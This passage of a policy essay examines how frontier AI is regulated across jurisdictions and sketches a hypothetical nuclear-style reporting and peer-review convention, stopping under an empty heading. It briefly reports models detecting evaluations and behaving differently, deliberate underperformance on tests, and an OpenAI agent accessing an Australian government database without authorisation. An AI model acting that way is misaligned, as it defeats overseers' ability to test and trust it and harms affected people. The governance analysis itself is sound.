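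The AI Act gives standards more legal weight. European standards bodies can write a *harmonised standard* at the Commission's request. Under Article 55, a developer that follows such a standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that the Commission assumes it has met the duties the standard covers. Until a suitable standard exists, developers can use the code of practice to show compliance. Under Article 40, those who write the standards are to take account of existing international ones that fit EU values, and under Article 56 the AI Office is to encourage codes of practice "taking into account international approaches". An international standard can therefore acquire legal force in Europe, but only after European bodies have put it into a standard of their own.

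China's technical standard is officially only a recommendation, but regulators use it to assess services before release, so a company would be unwise to ignore it. The White House Accord does not refer to any outside standard. Its signatories plan to "meet regularly to establish standards". Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits alleging that the companies coordinated to slow AI development.

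### Who pays the auditor?

Under the Accord, each company hires its own external auditor. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article from the think tank Council on Foreign Relations, compares companies that fund their own evaluators with the banks and other issuers that paid for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The classification society that certified the *Erika* had the same conflict of interest. The pressure on AI auditors may be greater because only a handful of companies need these audits.

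Even an honest auditor needs enough access to do the work. The same article explains that evaluators now get access at the company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time. A company could offer the finished model but withhold its training records or an earlier version without safeguards. The EU's code of practice calls for independent external evaluators in most cases, but companies may go without them if a proper search finds nobody qualified. This exception is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but it gives companies little reason to help train more.

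ARI sees no healthy market of independent verifiers yet and wants the government to do the verification first. It distinguishes *compliance*, whether a developer does what its framework promises, from *adequacy*, whether the framework is good enough. Private verifiers could later help with compliance, but the government would always judge adequacy. If enough good verifiers appeared, each developer would choose one for each type of risk and the government would assign another. Regulators could then see whether developers' chosen verifiers were consistently more lenient than the assigned ones.

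The Council on Foreign Relations article instead proposes letting AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, but not for the work of deciding what "safe" means. This would help with standards, but somebody would still have to pay the people who inspect each company. A compulsory levy that the regulator collected and spent would be simpler, since a company couldn't withhold it after a bad report.

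### Should developers write the details?

Developers have a decent case for setting the technical details themselves. They employ most of the people who know how to test frontier models, and regulators have no settled science to base rules on. Models also change faster than laws. A company can change its own test in a week, but if Congress specified a test today, the best models might pass it easily before the law took effect.

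Nuclear regulators accept a version of this argument. Electrabel wrote its own safety case, but Belgium's regulator, which had no commercial interest in the reactor, decided whether it was good enough. A frontier developer that judges its own results has a strong financial reason to decide that its model is safe, particularly if a competitor is about to release a model. If the model fails a test, the developer can also change the test within a week.

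ARI proposes letting developers contribute to the standards but not write them. Regulators would raise the minimum level of safety for everyone based on what the best companies had shown to be possible, and they could never lower it. This should suit a careful company, because its competitors would have to bear the same costs. But a company might decide not to try voluntary precautions if it expected them to become compulsory, although it would be hard to keep any it did try secret from examiners.

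### Who could file a credible report today?

The table applies the nuclear tests to the position in December 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Duty on the developer | Regulator | Check on the developer's claims | Credible report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Strong powers, but part of a body that promotes AI | The Commission can test models and demand access | Yes, if frank about independence |
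| United States, federal | No specific duty in law | Small testing centre without power over releases | Tests under unpublished terms | No |
| California, New York and Illinois | Publish a safety plan and follow it | State offices that can't license models | Incident reports, and audits in Illinois | Only in part |
| United Kingdom | None specific to frontier AI | Expert testers without legal powers | Tests by agreement | No |
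| China | Assess security before public release | Strong powers, little outside scrutiny | Official tests before release | On public services, but not on catastrophic risk |

The EU would probably have to file the report for its members, because the Commission supervises these models itself. The European Atomic Energy Community is a precedent, since it belongs to the Convention on Nuclear Safety alongside its member states. But France's Mistral is the best-known developer based in the EU, so the report would mostly describe how the EU supervises other countries' companies.

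Most frontier developers are based in the United States or China, and neither country could file a credible report on catastrophic risk. China's regulator can stop a release and could fairly quickly extend its tests to cover weapons and loss of control, but other governments would have trouble verifying the results. The United States has more of the necessary expertise and much more public debate. It could describe its state laws and the Accord, but it would have to leave the sections on federal duties and enforcement powers blank, and it could not explain its testing framework without first publishing it.

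## Are there international standards and reviewers for frontier AI?

Governments have no agreed standard against which to report how they regulate frontier developers, and no international body is obliged to read such a report. Plenty of international work on AI safety does exist, with engineers writing standards, companies filling in questionnaires, scientists publishing assessments and government institutes testing models together. But nearly all of this work examines companies and their models rather than the governments that regulate them.

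### Standards for companies, but not for models

The best-known international standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. It describes a management system in which a company has an AI policy, assigns clear responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects its mistakes. Private auditors can certify a company against it, and Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. But the standard sets no limit on what a model may be able to do, so a company could presumably keep its certificate while training a very dangerous model, as long as it followed its own procedures.

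European standards bodies are working on a larger set at the European Commission's request. These standards are mostly for what the AI Act calls high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models still rely mainly on the Commission's code of practice. European law can therefore give an international standard legal weight, but there isn't yet much of a standard for frontier AI.

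The closest thing to an international standard for frontier AI is the set of commitments that 16 companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies were mostly American, but they included China's Zhipu AI and two from the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, with input from trusted outsiders, including its home government "as appropriate". If a company could not keep the risk below its thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. The companies did not have to agree on common thresholds, so each could set different limits and still meet its commitments.

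### What the frameworks leave out

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo from Oxford's AI governance programme, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with established risk management standards. Some of these standards are general, and others deal with AI, product safety or medical devices.

The biggest gap is in the thresholds. In aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers may disagree about whether a design meets that limit, but they know what it means. AI developers mostly define their thresholds by describing in words a catastrophe they want to avoid. Companies define the same danger differently, and some use one threshold for it while others use several levels. Ziosi and colleagues could not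 tell whether, even within one company, the same level stood for the same amount of risk for two different dangers, such as biological weapons and automated AI research.

The frameworks also don't explain how to get from a test result to a judgement about risk. The standards treat risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, but developers rely mainly on tests of what a model can do. If a model scores twice as high as human experts on virology questions, that shows it knows a lot about viruses, but not how many more people would attempt an attack with its help, or how many would succeed. A regulator needs at least a rough answer to those questions before it can call the risk acceptable.

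OpenAI's framework assesses "marginal risk", the risk a model adds compared with some baseline. If the baseline includes models that competitors have already released, each new release could make the next one look less dangerous. To be covered by the framework, a risk must also be measurable, among other criteria. This keeps the framework practical, but it could exclude a serious danger that nobody has worked out how to measure.

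Established standards have gaps too. The general standards that the memo examined don't explicitly cover serious incident reports and rarely include stress-testing by outsiders, while some developers' frameworks include both. Those standards also tend to lack the quick tests that Anthropic and Microsoft use to decide when a model needs a thorough one. ISO reviews its standards every five years, and ChatGPT did not exist five years before the memo appeared. Ziosi and colleagues therefore want new standards that combine the frameworks' specific tests with the older standards' discipline in defining and justifying risk. They compared documents, so developers' actual practice may be better or worse than the memo suggests.

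These gaps would make it hard to compare two home states. If each regulator adopted the thresholds set by its own country's companies, both could report full compliance while allowing very different levels of danger.

### A standards body run by the developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google want to write some of the missing standards themselves. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful systems before release, with the industry paying most of the cost. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with the other two companies, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's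 *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to model a new body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had yet set out what enforcement powers the new body would have. FINRA is private, but the law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join it, and a government commission approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. Without those features, the new body would be more like the nuclear operators' associations.

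Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted the government to take part in their planned AI safety organization. According to 李's summary of The Information's reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House had drafted an order to create a joint public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly objected. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

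The planned body would write rules for reporting incidents, support outside testing before release, certify auditors and explain how companies should carry out their existing safety promises. The founders have not decided whether it should run tests itself, since the US government's testing centre already does some of this. They don't expect the first round to cover Meta or many developers of open models, although Meta has signed the White House Accord. The Accord's signatories are also due to set minimum standards for their internal controls, so American developers could soon have two overlapping sets of standards that they wrote themselves. CNA reports that a committee of each company's board should meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance with the Accord.

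The head of the Canadian developer Cohere has accused the largest American companies of forming a "cartel". He runs a competitor, so he isn't neutral, but his worry that a few companies will write the rules for everyone else is reasonable. Affected states have the same complaint and even less influence, because none of the reported plans gives foreign governments a say.

### What companies tell the OECD

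International reporting has advanced further than international standards. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, as part of the Hiroshima Process. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, launched a reporting framework to go with the code.

A company that chooses to take part fills in a seven-section questionnaire on topics such as how it identifies risks, protects its models from theft, deals with incidents and helps people recognise AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the answers online, where anyone can compare them. About 20 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, submitted answers in the first round in spring 2025. OECD staff have since written about the practices the companies reported, but they don't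 audit the answers or grade the companies.

The Hiroshima reports are a useful start because the companies answer the same questions in the same order. But each report resembles a short version of Electrabel's safety case, except that no regulator can reject it. Belgium's national report under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, by contrast, describes the regulator as well as the plants. OpenAI can describe its own tests in detail, but it is not in a position to report whether US officials have enough staff to check them, and its report cannot commit the US government to anything.

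### Experts who assess the science

Two groups of experts assess the evidence on AI risks. The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the first AI safety summit, which Britain hosted in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the more than 100 experts who write it, and a panel with members from about 30 countries and several international organisations advises them. The second full edition came out in February 2026. The report summarises what researchers know about general-purpose AI's capabilities, its risks and the available safeguards, but it doesn't recommend particular policies.

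The UN General Assembly created the other group, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals, not as government representatives. The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026 and has since begun issuing short briefs, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). It must present its findings at each meeting of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN's political forum on the subject. Bengio's group has had longer to build expertise, while the UN panel has a formal audience of all UN members, including China and Russia.

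In September the UN panel published a brief on the loss of human control, which discussed the July attack on Hugging Face. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged frontier developers and government testing institutes to share their expertise with the panel. The panel needs that help because it can't demand a company's records. It also has no mandate to judge whether a particular government should have prevented an incident.

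### Governments testing together

Government bodies that test AI models have their own network, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name is more accurate, because members spend much of their time working out how to test models. China did not belong to the network, whose ten members at that point were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

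The members have run at least three joint exercises. In the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one of Meta's Llama models on academic knowledge, made-up answers and its use of several languages. In the second, Singapore led tests of two open models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on subjects such as crime, privacy and attempts to get round the models' safeguards. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI system that graded the answers both varied between languages. A country relying on an automatic grader could therefore get the wrong result in its own language without noticing.

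The third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. The participants said they were more interested in learning how to run such tests than in the models' scores. Their published account lists nine of the network's ten members as participants, all but the United States, where most frontier developers are based.

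These exercises are probably the most useful technical work governments have done together on frontier AI, because they show where competent testers can disagree. But none was designed to approve a model for release. If a member institute found that a foreign model was dangerous, the network would have no power to make the developer's home state act.

### The leaders' statement

On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement by 22 political leaders from 20 countries (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). The statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), warns that the rapid development of frontier models "poses serious risks to safety and security" if nobody manages it properly.

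The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, and the president of the European Commission. The United States, China and Britain did not sign, and neither did France, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). So most of the signatories lead affected states, and the leading developers' home states did not sign.

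The leaders want companies to test models before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. Their largest request is that UN members explore a new institution that would set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI systems reach certain levels of capability. They don't say what those levels should be. *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, in The Straits Times, points out that they don't ask for a slowdown.

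Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The statement mentions both standards and verification, so it's unclear whether the institution would follow the IAEA's safety work or its much more intrusive safeguards. Leaving that choice open probably made the statement easier to sign.

The US government has already objected to global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned on 23 September that international discussion "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). He was speaking at the UN Security Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The US prefers to deal with China directly, and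 the two governments agreed that week to talk about AI incidents.

### What the UN has under way

The UN's Global Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026) reports that 170 countries took part. Finlay and her co-author, Costa Rica's technology minister, led the Dialogue's work on safety. They want the UN to compile a common baseline from existing material, including the Seoul commitments, the Hiroshima code and ISO's standards, which governments could use as a reference standard. This would be quicker than writing new rules, but the baseline would inherit the gaps in its sources, such as the lack of agreed thresholds.

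The Dialogue is open to every country on formally equal terms, which gives it legitimacy but makes agreement harder. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes the difficulty as getting beyond "the lowest common denominator". The first co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, reported in September that governments still disagreed about the scope, priorities and institutions of AI governance. Their successors, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, will hold the second Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Before a high-level UN review in September 2027, they also have to find some common understanding on priorities, which is a modest goal compared with a treaty.

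Even support for these bodies has become contentious. On 24 November a committee of the General Assembly approved a Russian draft resolution on the scientific panel and the Dialogue, by 79 votes to 57 with 42 abstentions. China, India and Brazil voted for it, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The draft affirms the UN's central role in discussions of AI. It also opposes the monopolisation of AI by a small group of countries and companies, and excludes military uses, according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Western countries opposed the draft. The full Assembly is due to hold the final vote in December, and since every member has a vote there too, the draft will probably pass. Its reported terms do not include a review of how states regulate their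 developers.

At a special summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres called for comparable safety assessments, common terms and shared lessons from serious incidents, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that he also wants governments to agree on a framework with independent oversight by next year. That deadline looks very optimistic, because the United States opposes global governance and the Dialogue's members haven't agreed on what kind of institution they want.

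### Does anyone review the home state?

On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, which made Australia a directly affected state. Its officials could read OpenAI's safety framework and its Hiroshima report, and they could contact the American testing centre through the network of institutes. But they could not reliably learn from these sources whether American authorities had checked OpenAI's controls or could order the company to improve them. If the problem had been a reactor, Australia could have put those questions to the US government under the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

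A few arrangements do examine governments. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, helps countries assess their readiness for AI, including their laws and institutions. The assessments are voluntary and cover AI policy in general, from schools to data protection. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, and the United States was among the first to sign. A country that joins must report to the other parties within two years. However, the treaty concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it gives each country considerable choice about how to apply it to private companies. A government's report could therefore discuss biased hiring software without covering how the government supervises frontier developers.

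| Arrangement | Who or what it examines | What it shows about a home state's regulation |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A company's management system | Nothing |
| Developer's safety framework | The company's own models | Nothing, unless the law requires it |
| Hiroshima report | A company, in its own words | Very little |
| *International AI Safety Report* and UN panel | The evidence on risks and safeguards | General patterns, but no verdict on a state |
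| Network of AI institutes | Test methods and a few models | Something about the skill of its testers |
| UNESCO assessment | A country's readiness for AI | Its general AI laws and institutions |
| Council of Europe treaty | A country's protection of rights | Possibly some duties on companies |

None of them reviews how a home state regulates its frontier developers. The Council of Europe treaty comes closest in form, because it requires states to report to one another. The network of institutes has more of the right expertise, but its members have no duty to answer questions about their own countries' laws.

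### Should standards come first?

One argument for leaving this gap open is that the technical standards aren't ready. If governments haven't agreed on how dangerous a model may be or how to test it, reviewers from different countries could reach opposite conclusions about the same regulator. Even after decades of practice, the nuclear parties still judge countries inconsistently. A premature standard could also do harm, because if governments settled on a weak test now, companies could train their models to pass it and claim to meet an international standard, and replacing the test could take years.

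The usual reply is that early nuclear standards were limited too. The IAEA's first safety publication, in 1958, covered handling radioisotopes, not running power plants. The agency began a full set of standards for nuclear plants only in the mid-1970s, about 20 years after the first plants started producing electricity. Even the Convention has no numerical limits, and much of its review covers each country's laws and regulator. Reviewers could ask a home state about its AI laws and regulator today, before anyone agrees on a virology test.

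This reply is partly persuasive. Nuclear engineers could measure radiation and had a much clearer idea of what they were trying to prevent than AI researchers, who disagree about which disasters are plausible. A model that does well in a test may behave differently afterwards. The nuclear industry's long period with limited standards is also a poor example, since Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both happened while the IAEA's system was still young.

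Governments can therefore begin reviewing one another's AI regulation without mature technical standards, but no one can treat a favorable review as evidence that a model is safe until those standards mature. An early review would have the same blind spot as the IAEA's 2007 review of Japan's nuclear regulator. It could still establish, with a few hours of a competent lawyer's work, whether a regulator has the legal power to see a developer's test results and stop a release.

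## What would a reporting and peer review convention for frontier AI look like?

A home state can currently ignore other countries' questions about how it regulates its AI developers. The only binding AI treaty, the Council of Europe's, does little to change this. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that the treaty created no obligation aimed at general-purpose models for the eight jurisdictions in its sample that had negotiated or signed it. A convention like the one for nuclear safety would require home states to answer such questions on a fixed schedule, in front of other governments.

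### What others have proposed

Several published proposals contain parts of such a convention. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) starts with national rules. Developers would first have to tell their government about large training runs, and later submit risk assessments, protect their models from theft and let outsiders test them before release. An international agency would then harmonise and monitor these national systems.

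*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes writing more of this directly into a treaty. Auditors would examine any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, along with its developer's security and governance. A network of government AI institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Both proposals would give international bodies much more power than the nuclear review meetings have.

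Scholefield and colleagues also describe a framework convention proposed by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others. A framework convention is a treaty that sets out general duties and leaves the details to later agreements. Under this one, only a joint international laboratory could develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could develop models above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safeguards existed.

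Other writers follow nuclear safety more closely. *Towards an international regulatory framework for AI safety* (Cha, 2024) draws on the IAEA's regulatory practices for nuclear safety. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) cites the Convention on Nuclear Safety, including its peer reviews, as a precedent for a system centred on the United Nations. Researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge jointly led that work, so the nuclear model has at least some appeal in both China and the West.

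Two further works are useful for particular provisions. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) goes through 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states' nuclear programmes and considers an AI equivalent for each. These are safeguards tools, but some would also help reviewers check a safety report. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) suggests that a body like the IAEA's emergency centre could help countries prepare for AI emergencies.

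### A draft convention

The draft below is hypothetical, and no government has proposed it. In the last column, a name marks a provision that follows a published proposal, and "new" marks one adapted from the nuclear convention for this draft.

| Part | What the draft requires | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | It covers models above a training threshold, from the start of training, whether or not the developer ever releases them | Threshold from the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review; internal use is new |
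| Regulator | The state has a regulator, separate from bodies that promote AI, that can see test results and stop training, internal use or release | New, except that Belfield proposes powers over training and release |
| Prime responsibility | National law makes the developer responsible for its models' safety, including models that only its own staff use | New |
| Safety assessment | The developer submits a safety case before a large training run, and updates it before internal use and before release | Belfield for training; the updates are new |
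| Security | The developer protects its models from theft to a level that the regulator sets | Belfield |
| Emergency plans | The developer and the state practise shutting a model down and warning other countries | New, with an international contact centre from Wasil |
| National report | The state reports every year, and reviewers compare the report with other information | New, with the comparison from Krawec |
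| Review | Other states question the report and publish findings that the home state cannot block | New |
| Shortfalls | The state explains at the next review what it has done, and faces no penalty | Nuclear convention, unchanged |

The EU's AI Office, the American testing centre and Britain's AI Security Institute would all fail a strict rule on the regulator's independence, because each belongs to a larger body that also promotes AI. It would be better to let a state join first and report on its progress towards independence. The nuclear negotiators made a similar choice when they let countries with unsafe reactors join and improve the reactors later.

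A safety case for AI would be a structured argument, with evidence, that a training run is acceptably safe. Belfield suggests that it describe the model's expected capabilities and risks, the developer's security and its plans for testing. Outside assessors could comment on it, and regulators might eventually have to approve it before training began. He points to five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, and wrote that no company met the third as of September 2024. That level should stop criminal gangs but probably not a foreign intelligence service.

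Emergency planning needs more adaptation. A plan for a nuclear accident covers measures such as evacuating the surrounding area, whereas an AI developer would have to cut off users, cancel the model's passwords and access rights, and perhaps ask several cloud companies to shut down copies. The draft would also set a deadline for warnings, which leaves a state less room for judgement than the nuclear notification treaty does. For example, a home state that learned one of its developers' models had entered a computer system in another country without permission would have to warn that country within 24 hours. This rule would have covered the OpenAI agent that got into an Australian government database in 2026.

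The review meeting would also differ from the nuclear one. About a third of the parties to the nuclear convention have an operating plant, so many of the governments asking questions expect to face them later. Only a few countries have frontier developers, so most reviewers of AI regulation would come from affected states that never expect to be reviewed. They would have less reason to go easy on a home state, but they might also know less about the subject, and a home state could complain that it was the only one being reviewed. Under the draft, three experts from different countries would write the findings. The home state could attach a reply but not change the text, which would make the review more credible but joining less attractive.

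### A sample national report

Imagine a country called Norvia with two frontier developers, A and B. All the details in its report are invented.

| Section | What Norvia reports | What another state might ask |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Law | Developers need consent to train or release a covered model, but not to use one internally | When will the law cover internal use? |
| 2. Regulator | It has 90 posts, of which 24 are vacant, and 18 staff who can test models | Why are so many posts vacant? |
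| 3. Covered models | There are seven: four released, two in internal use and one in training | How does the regulator know about the internal ones? |
| 4. Safety cases | It received six, accepted four, and accepted the other two after changes | What changed? |
| 5. Security | A meets the required level, while B has until June to do so | Why may B keep training in the meantime? |
| 6. Incidents | There were four serious ones. Developers reported three, and a foreign company reported the other | Why did the developer miss it? |
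| 7. Emergency exercise | Cutting off every user of one model took five hours, against a target of two | What caused the delay? |
| 8. Last review | Norvia carried out five of eight suggestions and rejected one because of its cost | What about the other two? |
| 9. Withheld material | It withheld test questions about biological weapons and details of B's security weaknesses | Can a reviewer with security clearance see them? |

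A careful reader would notice that Norvia has seven covered models but only six safety cases. The explanation may be innocent, such as a model that is older than the law, but Norvia would have to give it in front of other governments. Most of the questions in the table require no knowledge of how to build a model, so an affected state with a small staff could ask them.

Norvia could still leave out an eighth model. Krawec explains that the IAEA deals with this sort of problem in safeguards by comparing what the state reports, what the agency's own inspectors collect, and all other information, including news, scientific papers and tips from other states. The agency's system for public sources gathers new material twice a day, and analysts check the entries by hand. An AI version could collect research papers, company announcements, patent filings and shipping records for computer hardware.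 If these suggested that developer A was running far more chips than seven models needed, the reviewers would have good reason to ask why.

Krawec considers a public database of this kind highly feasible, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. She rates extra voluntary reporting by developers as moderately feasible. She gives a low rating to a confidential inventory of all the hardware in a data centre, since it would need an international body with the power to demand it. The draft convention would therefore have the IAEA's first and third streams but not its second, unless the home state invited a mission.

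### Models can move and multiply

A reactor stays at a site the government knows about, but a developer can quickly copy an AI model to another country, or use it for months before telling anyone outside the company. The developer can also publish the model's *weights*, the numbers that the model learns in training. Anyone with suitable hardware can then use the weights to run the model, and a regulator cannot recall them.

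Even the threshold for deciding which models a convention would cover is uncertain. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would start regulating models at between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations of training computation, a ten-thousandfold range. Better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less computation, so any fixed threshold goes out of date. One proposal would have governments meet at least once a year to revise it, while two researchers suggest revising it as often as every couple of months. Researchers also disagree about whether to count computation used after the main training run.

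Frontier training still takes huge data centres and scarce chips, so Belfield expects regulators to need to watch only five to ten large companies. The draft therefore ties duties to the developer and the stages of its work rather than to a place. A safety case is due before training starts, so the regulator should know about a model before there is anything to copy. If the developer moves the model to a data centre abroad, the developer's home state still has to report on it, and the host state could help with inspections.

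This works less well if frontier training stops needing so much concentrated hardware. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would then be much harder to justify. For published weights, the convention can govern only the decision to publish. The safety case should assume that someone will remove the safeguards and that the developer will never get the model back. After publication, the home state would be reporting on a model it could not control, as Ukraine reports on the Zaporizhzhia plant without controlling it.

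### Reviewers have no accepted test of "safe enough"

Safeguards inspectors can count centrifuges and measure traces of uranium. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that AI capabilities can't be verified in the same way, because a test can show that a model is able to do something but can't prove that it is unable to. Some models also detect when they are being tested, with up to 80 percent accuracy in research he cites, and behave differently. Small changes to a test's wording can alter the result, and Britain's AI institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a model as safe.

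Scholefield and colleagues describe Righetti's argument that a model that cannot answer hard biology questions probably cannot help an amateur make a biological weapon. Answering them correctly doesn't show that a model can help, since laboratory work takes more than answers. Simple tests may therefore be good only for clearing weak models. For strong models, Righetti suggests more convincing tests, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts with AI get further than non-experts without it. But simple tests cannot reliably clear even a weak model if it might deliberately do badly.

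Reviewers could still examine how Norvia's regulator reached its decisions, including who chose the tests, whether its staff repeated any of them, and what result would have led it to refuse. Other researchers covered by Scholefield and colleagues want developers to provide positive evidence of safety, so that a lack of evidence counts against them. A reviewer could check whether a regulator applies that rule without having to agree with the regulator about a particular model.

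Some useful figures don't require understanding the model, such as the share of serious incidents that outsiders discovered first and the time it takes to shut a model down. Regulators could also exchange a few old safety cases, with the companies' names removed, and see whether they would have made the same decisions. If one regulator accepted a case that three others rejected, the disagreement would be useful to know about even if nobody could prove who was right.

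### Reports could give away secrets

A full report on a frontier developer could show competitors how the company trains its models, show criminals which safeguards are weak, and show foreign intelligence services what the home state's own agencies can do.

These worries get worse as the subject gets more technical. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a study by Jeffrey Ding of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety and security. Sharing information about the more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing something sensitive. The United States and China have little of that trust in each other on AI. But a history of early nuclear policy by Zaidi and Dafoe, also cited by Hatz, argues that too much secrecy can damage an organisation's decisions and the trust that cooperation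 needs.

A review of the regulator needs far fewer secrets than a review of the model. Another government can find out whether Norvia's officials saw the results of a biological weapons test, and whether they had the power to act on them, without seeing a single question from the test. The draft would divide the material into three layers:

- a public report with the laws, staff numbers, totals and decisions
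- a confidential annex for reviewers, with summaries of safety cases and incidents
- material that stays with the regulator, which has to list it and give a reason for withholding it

Krawec makes a similar suggestion for hardware inventories, which developers would submit in confidence, as states submit their declarations to the IAEA. The draft would reverse one nuclear practice by publishing the findings on each country but keeping more of the evidence confidential.

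The third layer is the weak point, because a government could hide an embarrassing failure by calling it a security matter. Reviewers from a country that both sides trust could check a sample of the withheld files, but the home state would want a say in choosing those reviewers and might choose friendly ones. For the United States and China, a good public report and a very thin annex seem to be the most that is realistic at first.

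### Three years is a long time in AI

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the median leading model between February 2024 and June 2026 kept its position for seven weeks. Nuclear review meetings are normally three years apart, so at that rate the lead would change about 22 times between meetings. There would be fewer changes if a few models led for much longer than seven weeks.

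Researchers also measure progress by a model's *task horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it can complete half the time. In June 2026 Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself*, put the doubling time at roughly four months. If that continued for 36 months, there would be nine doublings:

2^(36/4) = 2⁹ = 512

If models could do one-hour tasks at the time of one meeting, models would be able to do 512-hour tasks by the next, which is about three months of full-time work.

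| Period | Changes of leading model | Doublings | Growth in task horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months, between nuclear review meetings | 22 | 9 | 512 times |
| 12 months, between annual reports | 7 | 3 | 8 times |
| 7.5 months, from nuclear report to meeting | 5 | 1.9 | 3.7 times |
| 2 months, from a faster report to its meeting | 1 | 0.5 | 1.4 times |

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If it were seven months instead of four, the task horizon would grow about 35-fold in three years instead of 512-fold. A model's danger also doesn't rise in proportion to its task horizon. But even on the slower trend, a report written 7.5 months before the meeting would describe models that developers had already replaced.

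Laws and regulators change much more slowly than models, so a review's finding on whether Norvia's regulator could stop a release would probably still be right a year later. This is the best argument for periodic review, but it fails when a new kind of model makes an old power useless. For instance, a regulator that can only stop public releases would have seemed adequate until developers began using their most dangerous models internally.

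#### Annual reports

An annual report would cut the gap to three doublings, and it could be short, covering mainly what had changed. Each home state would have more work than under the nuclear convention, but its peers would have less to read, with perhaps half a dozen reports a year compared with about 85 for the nuclear parties in the 2026 cycle. The time between the report and the meeting would also have to shrink to about two months.

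#### Event-triggered reviews

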